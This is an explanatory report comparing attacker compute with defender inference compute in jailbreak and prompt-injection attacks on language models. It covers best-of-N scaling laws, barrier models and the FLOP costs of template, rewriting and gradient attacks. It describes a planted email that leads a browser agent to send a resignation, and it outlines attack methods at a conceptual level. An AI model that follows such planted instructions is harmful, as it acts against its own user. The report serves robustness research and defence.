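# Attacker compute versus defender inference compute in attacks on AI models

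## What do the two sides spend, and how can their spending be compared?

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies now connect these models to browsers, mailboxes and code repositories, so a model's reply can be an action as well as an answer. An attack on a model is an input designed to produce an output that the model's developer or user does not want. Developers have mostly defended against attacks by training models on examples of what to refuse. A newer option is to have the model do more computation each time it answers, usually by reasoning for longer. Attackers can also spend more, by trying more inputs or searching harder for one that works. Researchers have measured the effects of both kinds of spending, but the two sides' spending is rarely in the same units.

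### A planted email and a forbidden article

The agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, views pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. This makes it a higher-value target, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In an OpenAI demonstration described by CyberScoop, an automated attacker plants an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to write to the user's boss and resign on the user's behalf. Later the user wants an out-of-office reply and gives the agent that job. While working on it, the agent comes across the planted email, takes its text as an order, and sends the resignation. This attack is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads in order to override those of its user or developer.

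A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid, and the attacker is usually the user. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that each receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt.

If one model breaks on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% failure score, even though the second took ten times the effort to break. In classical computer security, the computational effort an adversary needs to breach a system is called its work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders could protect a model by making attacks expensive, as well as by making them fail more often, since real attackers have finite budgets and want a return on them. This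 reasoning supports spending computation on defense, but that only works if the attacker's costs rise faster than the defender's or the attacker runs out of money first.

### What each side spends

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the outcome it wants within a stated budget. The budget can be the most important part of that definition. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected a large set of prompt injections, most of them from live websites, and tested a sample on seven models acting as browser agents, with 1,024 tasks for each model. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. Other language models then rewrote each failed injection based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 total attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and to 95.41% against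 Kimi K2.

Those 64 attempts are an attacker budget, the amount of resources the attacker is allowed to use. Other researchers measure it in prompt tokens, optimisation steps or floating-point operations. The rewriting also makes this an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against a particular defence, unlike a static attack, which is the same for every model.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. A black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker can also read its weights, the numbers set by training, and compute gradients through it, which show how to change the input to make the unwanted output more likely. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a white-box attack that tunes "soft tokens", strings of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Ordinary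 customers cannot submit soft tokens, but the researchers included the attack partly because it might give an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The defender mainly spends inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have improved their systems by letting them use more inference compute on intermediate steps before a final answer, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A reasoning model is trained to write out such steps, and the text it writes before its final answer is its reasoning chain. Longer chains use more inference compute because the model has to compute every token.

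Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, varied how much reasoning two such models (o1-preview and o1-mini) did and, separately, the attacker's resources. They recorded how often each attack succeeded at each combination of reasoning and attacker resources. They did not train the models against the attacks, and they lengthened the reasoning just as one would to get better answers to ordinary questions.

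### The exchange rate

The two sides' spending can be plotted on a chart, with the defender's on the horizontal axis and the attacker's on the vertical. Both axes are logarithmic, so a doubling covers the same distance anywhere on the chart. A line connects the points where the attack succeeds equally often, say half the time. If the defender's spending helps at all, the line rises to the right, because the attacker has to spend more to keep the same success rate.

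When the defender multiplies its budget by k, the exchange rate is the factor by which the attacker must multiply its own to keep the same success rate. If the slope of the line is s, that factor is k^s.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) drew this chart for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The slopes were below 1 at every model size they plotted, which gives the attacker the advantage. At a slope of 1, the success rate stays the same if both sides double their spending. At a slope of 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much only forces the attacker to spend twice as much. A slope above 1 favors the defender. At a slope of 2, for example, a defender who doubles their spending forces the attacker to spend four times as much.

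The slope describes growth but not the starting level. With a slope of 1, the attacker could spend a thousandth of what the defender spends, and that ratio would stay the same however much both budgets grew. Comparing their spending therefore also requires the height of the line, which depends on actual costs.

A small example shows where a slope might come from. Suppose that each attempt against a model has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.98^n, and the attacker has an even chance of at least one success once this falls to a half:

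n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.98) ≈ 34.3

So the attacker needs 35 attempts. Suppose the defender lengthens the model's reasoning and the chance per attempt drops to 1%. The same calculation with 0.99 gives about 69.0, so the attacker now needs 69 attempts. Halving the chance roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, n, and this holds for any small chance p because n is close to 0.69/p.

The less extra reasoning the defender needs, the higher the slope and the better the result for the defender. The slope is 1 if the defender's reasoning has to double, 0.5 if it has to grow fourfold, and about 0.3 if it has to grow tenfold. If 40% more reasoning is enough, the slope is about 2, which strongly favors the defender.

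The example relies on two assumptions that often fail: that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. The attackers in *BrowseSafe++* learned a good deal from theirs. The benefit of the defender's compute can also vary. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents evidence that extra inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, so that training on attacked data increases the robustness gained from each unit of inference compute. The amount of attacker compute that extra reasoning can offset therefore depends on the model and the attack.

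### Why published curves are hard to compare

The most visible problem in comparing spending is that it is measured in different units. In different panels of a single figure, Zaremba and colleagues measure the attacker's resources by prompt length, number of queries, number of optimisation steps, and number of injections on a web page. It is not obvious how many queries should count as equal to one optimisation step, so Ehghaghi and colleagues convert everything to floating-point operations.

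If every attempt costs the same, switching the unit from attempts to dollars moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But if an attacker's program rereads all its earlier failures before each new attempt, the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts, and a slope of 1 in attempts becomes a slope of about 2 in tokens. A paper that counts attempts could therefore report parity where one that counts tokens would report an advantage for the defence, even if the experiment were the same.

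The defender's axis can also measure different things. For attacks that consist of one long prompt, Zaremba and colleagues plot the computation the defender uses to reason about that prompt. For the attack in which a language model keeps revising its prompts, they plot the defender's computation over the attacker's whole run, up to the first success or the 25th attempt. A longer run of this attack therefore puts a point further to the right, even if the defender does no more reasoning on any single message.

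A defender trains a model once and spreads that compute over every later answer, whereas longer reasoning adds compute to each answer, including answers to harmless requests. Attackers can also either reuse the result of one search or search again for each example. Zaremba and colleagues optimised their soft tokens in one run and then tested them on problems not used in that run, whereas Howe and colleagues ran their gradient-based search separately for each example. If an attacker successfully reuses one discovery a thousand times, the search compute per success is a thousandth of the total. A curve of search effort against success on a single example does not show this.

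"Success" is the hardest term to define. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that despite its name, the attack success rate usually counts the goals achieved, not the attacks that succeeded. A researcher attacks each harmful request on a list, perhaps many times, and reports the share of requests the model complied with at least once. The researcher can therefore raise the rate just by counting more tries per request.

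Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The higher-scoring method got 392 responses per request (eight at each of 49 settings of the model), and a scoring program picked the most promising. The other got a single response, after 500 steps of optimisation. If a request has even a 1% chance of yielding a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone as an attack, sending a set of unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published jailbreaking methods scored 88% against the same model, though with a different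 judge.

In most studies, another model judges whether a response is harmful, and its mistakes are a further source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Even when the check is reliable, the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, and 7.90% when the goal required changing the state of an application.

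Slopes measured within one study, with one attack and one judge, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### Where the question comes from

The general question predates reasoning models and comes from security studies. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. Some earlier writers had treated the balance as a fixed ratio, which Garfinkel and Dafoe saw no reason to assume. Under a fixed ratio of 3:1, an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence should need just $6 million to beat a $2 million one.

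They started instead from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. The investments can be measured in money, in capabilities such as armoured divisions, or in the utility each side gives up, and no measure is best for every purpose. The next step is to fix a level of success, find the smallest A that reaches it, and see how the ratio of D to A changes as D grows. The slope on the chart gives the same information. A slope of 1 means that the ratio stays constant, as the older definition assumed, and a slope below 1 means that the attacker needs to invest less relative to the defender as D grows.

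Doubling what a defender spends can more than double the protection. For example, a wall along half a border gives almost no protection, because an attacker can walk around it. Spending twice as much completes the wall and gives far more than twice the protection.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also model the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so it can expect A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws, where A and D are the numbers each side finds. If both find one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable ones. If both find five, it can expect 2.5. At nine each, the number falls back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

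The exchange rate between attacker and defender changes as D grows. To get one usable flaw on average, an attacker must find 10/(10 − D) flaws. When D doubles from two to four, that requirement rises by a third, from 1.25 to 1.67, a log-log slope of about 0.4. When D doubles again to eight, the requirement triples to 5, a slope of about 1.6. When D exceeds nine, no amount of attacker effort is enough. Someone who measured only the first doubling would conclude that the defence was losing and would keep losing.

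The reversal happens here because the defender can eventually find every flaw, and the attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender has found it. Missile defence is probably different. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the expected number of missiles that get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to change that.

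It is unclear which of these cases a language model resembles. Nobody can list all the inputs an attacker might write, and Zaremba and colleagues compare training against known attacks to a game of whack-a-mole. Reasoning at inference time might handle the inputs that training misses, because the model can apply a rule to an input nobody foresaw. But if the model has a small chance of misapplying the rule each time, it is more like the ship with its interceptors, and an attacker with enough attempts will eventually get through.

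## How does success grow as the attacker makes more attempts?

The earlier example covered a single request with a 2% chance of success per attempt. A benchmark contains many requests, and the chance per attempt can be a thousand times higher for one than for another. This variation determines how fast the attack success rate rises with more attempts. The simplest attacker to analyse uses best-of-N sampling, making N independent attempts at each request and succeeding if at least one works.

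### From one request to a benchmark

Call the chance of success per attempt p. The request survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Survival therefore falls exponentially, and few requests last much beyond 1/p attempts. The success rate for the benchmark is one minus the average survival:

ASR(N) = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N over all requests

Two invented benchmarks of 160 requests each illustrate the effect of averaging. Both have an average p of 0.053. In the first, p is 0.1 for 80 requests, 0.01 for 40, 0.001 for 20, 0.0001 for 10, and 0.00001 for the last 10. In the second, p is 0.053 for every request.

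| Attempts at each request | Expected unbroken requests, mixed benchmark | Expected unbroken requests, uniform benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 10 | 104 | 93 |
| 100 | 53 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0 |

The uniform and mixed benchmarks have the same success rate after one attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all of the uniform benchmark, but a third of the mixed one remains unbroken. From there, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unbroken share. This share follows a power law in the number of attempts N, proportional to N^(−0.3), since 10^(−0.3) is about one half. No single request follows this power law. Within each group of equally hard requests, the unbroken share falls exponentially once N passes 1/p, where p is that group's success rate per attempt, but a smaller and harder group always remains.

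### Where the power law came from

Researchers first observed the curve of success against number of attempts in experimental data. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 159 harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench, sending each model up to 10,000 versions of every request with random changes to spelling and capitalisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unaltered wording. It complied with 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000.

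Best-of-N Jailbreaking found that −ln(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate, fell roughly as a × N^(−b) over N attempts. This quantity is close to the failure rate once the attack has succeeded on most requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b works out to about 0.28 between 100 and 10,000 attempts. The exponent b was similar for many models, while the constant a varied a lot. If two models have the same b but different a, one needs a constant multiple of the other's attempts to reach the same ASR. Most of these models therefore differed in how many attempts they withstood, not in how quickly further attempts raised the ASR.

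A fit to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. However, the forecasts were too low for the models that ended with high success rates, and the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly below the straight line, so the exponent may already have been changing.

Two other results from the same study support treating attempts as tosses of a weighted coin. An altered prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time. Requests that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for the others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so p depends partly on the request.

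Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed these data and confirmed that each individual request followed the exponential law. They then worked out which mixtures of requests produce a power law. If the density of requests with per-attempt success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, the share still unbroken after N attempts is roughly the integral of e^(−pN) × p^(b−1). Substituting u = pN turns this into a constant times N^(−b). They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a benchmark that follows a power law with exponent b must have this density near zero.

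This explains why the attack's failure rate against Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, an exception that had puzzled Hughes and colleagues. Every request in the set succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks have the tail needed to produce a power law because designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to notice and report a power law than a messier curve. If so, the exponent depends on which requests the benchmark includes as well as on the model.

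The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, has exactly this density near zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that p follows one, which gives

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−b)

for large N. Here b is the first of the distribution's two parameters, and C depends on both. They made 100 attempts per request with three attack methods on two models, and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success frequency at face value, missed by 12.04. The simpler method goes wrong because it assigns p = 0 to any request that survived all 100 attempts, and such a request can then never break.

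### Does the power law last?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that it can give way to something much faster. Their theorem turns on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to p = 0, the unbroken share follows a power law. If p has a floor above zero, even for the safest request, the formula gains an exponential factor:

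unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−b) × e^(−μN)

When the floor is low, μ is about equal to it. With a floor of 1%, the extra factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and less than 0.0001 after 1,000.

In their experiments on Llama and OLMo models, success on plain requests followed the power law. Adding text that a search program had optimised to break the model produced the exponential term in weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B. A stronger model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that a strong enough attack raises every request's chance of success above zero.

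Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the crossover. The starting point is a model from physics, in which a particle needs a random kick to escape from a trap. A response begins on the safe side of a barrier, and the chance that it crosses to the unsafe side falls exponentially with the barrier's height:

p = e^(−(A + H/T)), with p capped at 1

A is a base barrier that is fixed for each request and follows a bell curve across requests. H is an extra barrier that changes whenever the attacker alters the prompt. For any one request, H follows an exponential distribution. Lower rates mean taller barriers, and the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve across requests. T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

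Five numbers then describe a model under a given kind of alteration. The table gives the values Biroli fitted for four of the five models tested, at T = 1.

| Parameter | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the base barrier A | 0.56 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 2.68 |
| Spread of A across requests | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mean log rate of H | 2.03 | −2.09 | −1.97 | 0.91 |
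| Spread of that log rate | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Correlation between A and the log rate | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.46 |

The first two columns compare the same model before and after assistant training, under the same amount of noise. About half of all attempts at a typical request get past both barriers on the base model, compared with about 1% on the trained one. The other columns can't be used to rank the models, because Biroli tuned the strength of the noise separately for each model family, but they do show that Gemma and Llama resist attacks differently. Nearly all of Gemma's barrier is there whatever the alteration, while Llama's base barrier is low and most of its protection depends on which alteration the attacker happens to try.

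That difference matters because the attacker has two budgets: N variations of a prompt, and M completions (separate responses) for each variation. A request survives with probability

[average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N

Suppose each completion succeeds with probability p = 0.2 for half of all variations, and the other half never work. Ten variations with one completion each all fail 35% of the time. One variation with ten completions fails 55% of the time, because that variation may be one that never works. In Biroli's model, the number of variations and the number of completions per variation, M, are interchangeable only while M is well below e^A, taking A at its mean. e^A is about 15 for Gemma and below 2 for Llama. If a completion costs as much as a new variation, the attacker does best with M = 1. Further completions of a prompt the model has already processed can be cheaper, in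 which case a handful per variation may be better.

The model differs from the power law in the tail. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are roughly those whose total barrier exceeds ln N. If total barriers follow a bell curve, very high ones are rarer than a power law requires, and they become rarer at an increasing rate. The exponent therefore grows roughly in proportion to ln N instead of staying fixed. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli measured a local exponent of about 0.1 at N = 2 and above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000.

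Biroli fitted the five numbers to 100 variations of 400 requests and accurately predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000 variations. The typical error was a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen assistants, against 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta law of Feng and colleagues. The five numbers reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 800 numbers fitted request by request. When Biroli changed the temperature, A stayed the same and the effect of H scaled as 1/T, consistent with the formula.

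Biroli has some direct evidence that something like a physical barrier exists inside the network, which good predictions alone do not prove. A simple readout of the model's internal activity, taken before it wrote anything, explained 69% of the variation in success between alterations of a request. Nudging an alteration in the direction that the readout associated with a lower barrier raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and nudging it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Equal nudges in random directions had almost no effect.

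### The hardest request on the list

The curve for the invented benchmark of 160 requests also becomes exponential at the end. About 13 requests remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, fewer than 4 after 100,000, and practically none after a million, because no group of requests is harder than the last ten. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once N passes 1/p for that request, the curve has to become exponential, regardless of the model.

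Biroli argues that this explains the reported crossover. To check, Biroli drew many random subsets of the 400 requests, in several sizes, and plotted the median curve for each size. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which happened later in larger subsets.

False positives from the judge can also create a turn in the curve. Biroli had two automated judges score the same responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under the more lenient judge, Granite Guardian, attacks on the hardest request succeeded about once in 111 attempts, so the curve turned at around N = 100. Under the stricter HarmBench classifier, all 10,000 attempts failed on some requests, and the fitted law put the turn near N = 20,000. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Of the responses Granite Guardian had flagged, 14% were harmful, compared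 with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, attacks on almost any request will appear to succeed within a few hundred attempts.

This also weakens Biroli's own headline figure. The exponent above 2 comes from the 3B model under the lenient judge, at budgets that mostly lie beyond the turn. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are better evidence, since no single request dominated until after 5,000 attempts. Its exponent rose from 0.33 at N = 30 to 0.89 at N = 3,000, or from 0.13 to 0.65 under the stricter judge. Ten times as many attempts halve the number of unbroken requests at an exponent of 0.33 and cut it almost eightfold at 0.89. A fixed exponent does not fit these results, so defenders who fit a power law to a small test will underestimate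 an attacker who makes many more attempts.

The case against Halder and colleagues is less complete. Biroli mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and checked one model with random character changes. The strongest attacks in the earlier study used optimised text, which could raise p on every request and create a real floor. Repeating those attacks on a much longer list would help to settle whether the floor is real. The crossover would move to larger N if it came from the length of the list, and stay in place if it came from a real floor.

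The evidence for the barrier model is also narrow. The five AI models tested have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and nearly all the requests came from one English-language set. The barrier model covers only attempts that do not build on one another, so it leaves out attackers, human or automated, that learn from each failure.

### What lowering the odds buys the defender

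The success rate at one attempt is the average of p across requests, and the easiest requests dominate that average. The success rate after thousands of attempts depends on the hardest requests, so the one-attempt rate is a poor predictor of it. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One made random changes to the text, and the other used a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. The trained model had the higher success rate at one attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random changes had a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for the trained model.

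The ranking of defences can also change with the number of attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests against two defences on the same model. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the second stopped 95.6%, but at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests against the first and on 10 against the second. The first defence's roughly 20 failures averaged fewer than two for each of those 12 requests, while the second's roughly 440 averaged about 44 for each of its 10.

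Extra attempts have to differ from one another to be informative. In an early version of their test, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off. This was in effect one attempt repeated, so the resulting curve did not show how well a persistent attacker would do.

When p is small, survival depends only on the product of p and N. If a defender divides p by ten for every request, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. This holds for any mix of easy and hard requests, and under all of the competing laws. The exchange rate for a single request therefore also applies to a whole benchmark. If k times as much reasoning divides every p by k^s, the attacker must make k^s times as many attempts. The gain can look modest when the number of attempts is fixed. On the mixed benchmark, for example,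 dividing every p by ten lowers the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 84% to 67%.

Uneven improvements are harder to value because their effect depends on how many requests the attacker wants to break. Suppose the defender improves only the 80 easiest requests in that benchmark, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01. Success at one attempt falls from 5.3% to 0.8%, which would look like a large improvement in a safety report. An attacker who wants to break 56 of the 160 requests now needs about 61 attempts at each instead of 10, an exchange rate of about six. An attacker who wants to break 134 of them still needs 1,000, so the defence provides no protection against that goal.

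Biroli concludes that, for a given average barrier, a model with a wide spread of barriers loses more requests to an attacker with a small budget but fewer to one with a very large budget, because a few of its barriers are far above the average. A defender could therefore give up some easy requests to protect the hardest, but this makes sense only if the requests given up do little harm. A success rate that counts every request equally cannot show whether they do.

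## How much computation does a successful attack take?

An attempt can take far more computation in one attack than in another. Someone who pastes a harmful request into a ready-made template runs the target model once per attempt, while a gradient attack can run it more than a hundred times to choose a single token. Ehghaghi and colleagues use floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, as a common unit and report their results in teraFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

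### The cost of one step

For every token it processes, a language model uses each of its weights, also called parameters, in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which turns an input into an output, therefore costs about

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about twice as much as a forward pass.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks. The template attack, JailBroken, puts the request into one of eight stock framings, chosen at random. Each step costs one response from the target and one pass through the model that judges it. The rewriting attack, PAIR, adds a pass through a third model, which reads the last failure and rephrases the request. The gradient attack, GCG, adds a short string of tokens to the request and improves it one token at a time. At each step it computes gradients once, tries 128 candidate replacements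 with a forward pass for each, and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues charge the gradient computation as three forward passes, which makes 131 in all:

template step = 2 × target × response + 2 × judge × judge's input

rewriting step = template step + 2 × rewriter × rewriter's text

gradient step = template step + 131 × 2 × target × (request + added string)

Here each model stands for its number of parameters and each text for its length in tokens.

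In a typical experiment, the target has 7 billion parameters, the response is 250 tokens long, and the request and string total 100 tokens. Generating the response takes 2 × 7 billion × 250, or 3.5 teraFLOPs. The gradient search takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 183 teraFLOPs. Before judging, one gradient step therefore takes as much compute as 53 template steps. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculated separately, in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, that one step of the same attack takes 92 times as much compute as sampling a response.

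Ehghaghi and colleagues say the judge's input is typically about 2,000 tokens. Processing that with an 8-billion-parameter judge would take 32 teraFLOPs, and including it would shrink the ratio from 53 to about 6. But the lowest total they report for a whole attack is 8.2 teraFLOPs, enough for that judge to process only about 500 tokens. The stated lengths and published totals are inconsistent, so the totals are safer for comparing models under the same attack than for measuring absolute compute.

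### Ten models and three attacks

The experiments covered ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from HarmBench (200) and JailbreakBench (100), a similar set. Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped at its first success. The researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds.

Their risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs used per request, with one point for each step limit. Their main summary figure, called the 50% compute here, is the average FLOPs used per request at the smallest step limit that breaks at least half the requests. The average includes requests that never broke, so an attacker who breaks half the list uses about twice the 50% compute for each success.

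The table gives the 50% cost on HarmBench in teraFLOPs. Where an attack never reached 50%, it gives the success rate after ten steps.

| Target model | Template | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on examples | 52.4 | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
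| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached (36%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Templates needed the least compute to reach 50% on every model, and the gradient attack needed the most. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026), an earlier study that also compared attacks on a shared FLOP axis, likewise found that attacks which rewrite prompts tend to use compute more efficiently than attacks which optimise tokens.

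Even the attacks that need the most compute take little in absolute terms. A full gradient run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. Increasing the compute an attack needs twentyfold does little to deter attackers if it still takes only three minutes.

### Do larger models cost more to break?

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed for a 50% success rate rises by a factor of 20 for the gradient attack but only 2.8 for templates. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the defender also uses about 15 times as much compute per token. The exchange rate, measured as the slope of attacker compute against defender compute on log scales, is therefore about 1.1 for the gradient attack and 0.4 for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that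 use a lot of compute and poorly against those that use little.

Much of that contrast comes from how compute is counted. Nearly all the compute in a gradient step goes to passes through the target, so a target 15 times larger needs almost 15 times as much compute per step, even if it is no harder to fool. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 to explain. The compute for a template attack, by contrast, barely depends on the target's size when the target is small. Generating a 250-token response with the 0.5B model takes 0.25 teraFLOPs, so almost all of the 8.2 teraFLOPs must come from the judge, which is the same size throughout.

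Success rates are better evidence here because they don't depend on how much compute each step takes. The gradient attack's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the template attack's fell from 99% to 94%. The largest model resists the gradient attack better, but by much less than the twentyfold figure suggests. When Beyer and colleagues compare models, they divide FLOPs by the number of parameters so that small models don't look weak merely because they take less compute to run.

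### Training stage and kind of harm

Tulu 3 is useful for studying the effect of training because its developers released the model after each stage. All three attacks succeeded on every request against the base model, which was trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning on example answers helped most, cutting the success rate within ten attack steps to 31% for the gradient attack and 50% for templates. The next two stages undid part of this. Template success rose to 67% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The finished model was still harder to break than the base model, but templates needed half as much compute to reach 50% success as they had after fine-tuning.

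The last training stage clearly affected only template attacks. Under the gradient attack, the amounts of compute needed for a 50% success rate before and after that stage are within each other's margins of error, and their order is reversed on JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial examples and that rewarding correct answers led to fewer careful refusals. They didn't test either explanation, and other developers' training may have different effects.

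Safety training also had mixed results. Qwen3 4B SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, took over 40% more compute to break with the rewriting attack and about 15% more with templates. But the gradient attack's success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. The training had used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like the strings the gradient attack produces.

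The compute needed also depends on what the attacker wants. With template attacks, the compute needed for a 50% success rate against SafeRL differed about fivefold between kinds of harm on HarmBench, with harassment taking the most and cybercrime the least. On JailbreakBench, which divides harms differently, the range was about threefold. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, attackers had more success per teraFLOP against SafeRL than against the original model. The average compute needed across all harms can therefore rise while the requests that matter most take less. The ordering of harms isn't universal. Safety training greatly increased the compute needed to obtain misinformation from SafeRL, but Wang and colleagues found misinformation easier to elicit than other harms across several model families.

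### Searching on a smaller model

An attacker without access to a closed model's weights can optimise the string on an open model, called a surrogate, and then send it to the closed model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used Qwen2.5 0.5B as the surrogate and Qwen3 8B as a stand-in for a closed target. They name a Tulu 3 model as the surrogate in one passage of their description, but name the small Qwen throughout their results. Within ten steps, the transferred strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off far below 50%.

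The paper's conclusion that surrogates reduce the compute an attacker needs is true for some attackers. A search step on the 0.5B model takes about a sixteenth of the compute of a step on the 8B target. On HarmBench, the transferred attack also achieved about five times as much success per teraFLOP as a direct gradient attack on the smaller Qwen3 4B. This is useful to an attacker who will accept answers to whichever requests succeed. But an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request has about a one-in-seven chance of getting it, and the plateau suggests that more searching on the same surrogate would add little.

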